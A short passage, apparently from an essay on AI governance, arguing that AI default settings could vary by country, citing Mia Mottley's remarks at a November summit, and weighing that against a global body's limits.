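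Defaults can vary by place, however. An AI company could use one setting in Indonesia and another in Norway, just as it already has to follow each country's laws. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. If countries chose most defaults for themselves, a global body would need to vote only on matters that cross borders, and unequal representation in that body would affect far fewer decisions. But a government could then choose defaults that its own residents dislike, and those residents would have no outside body to appeal to.
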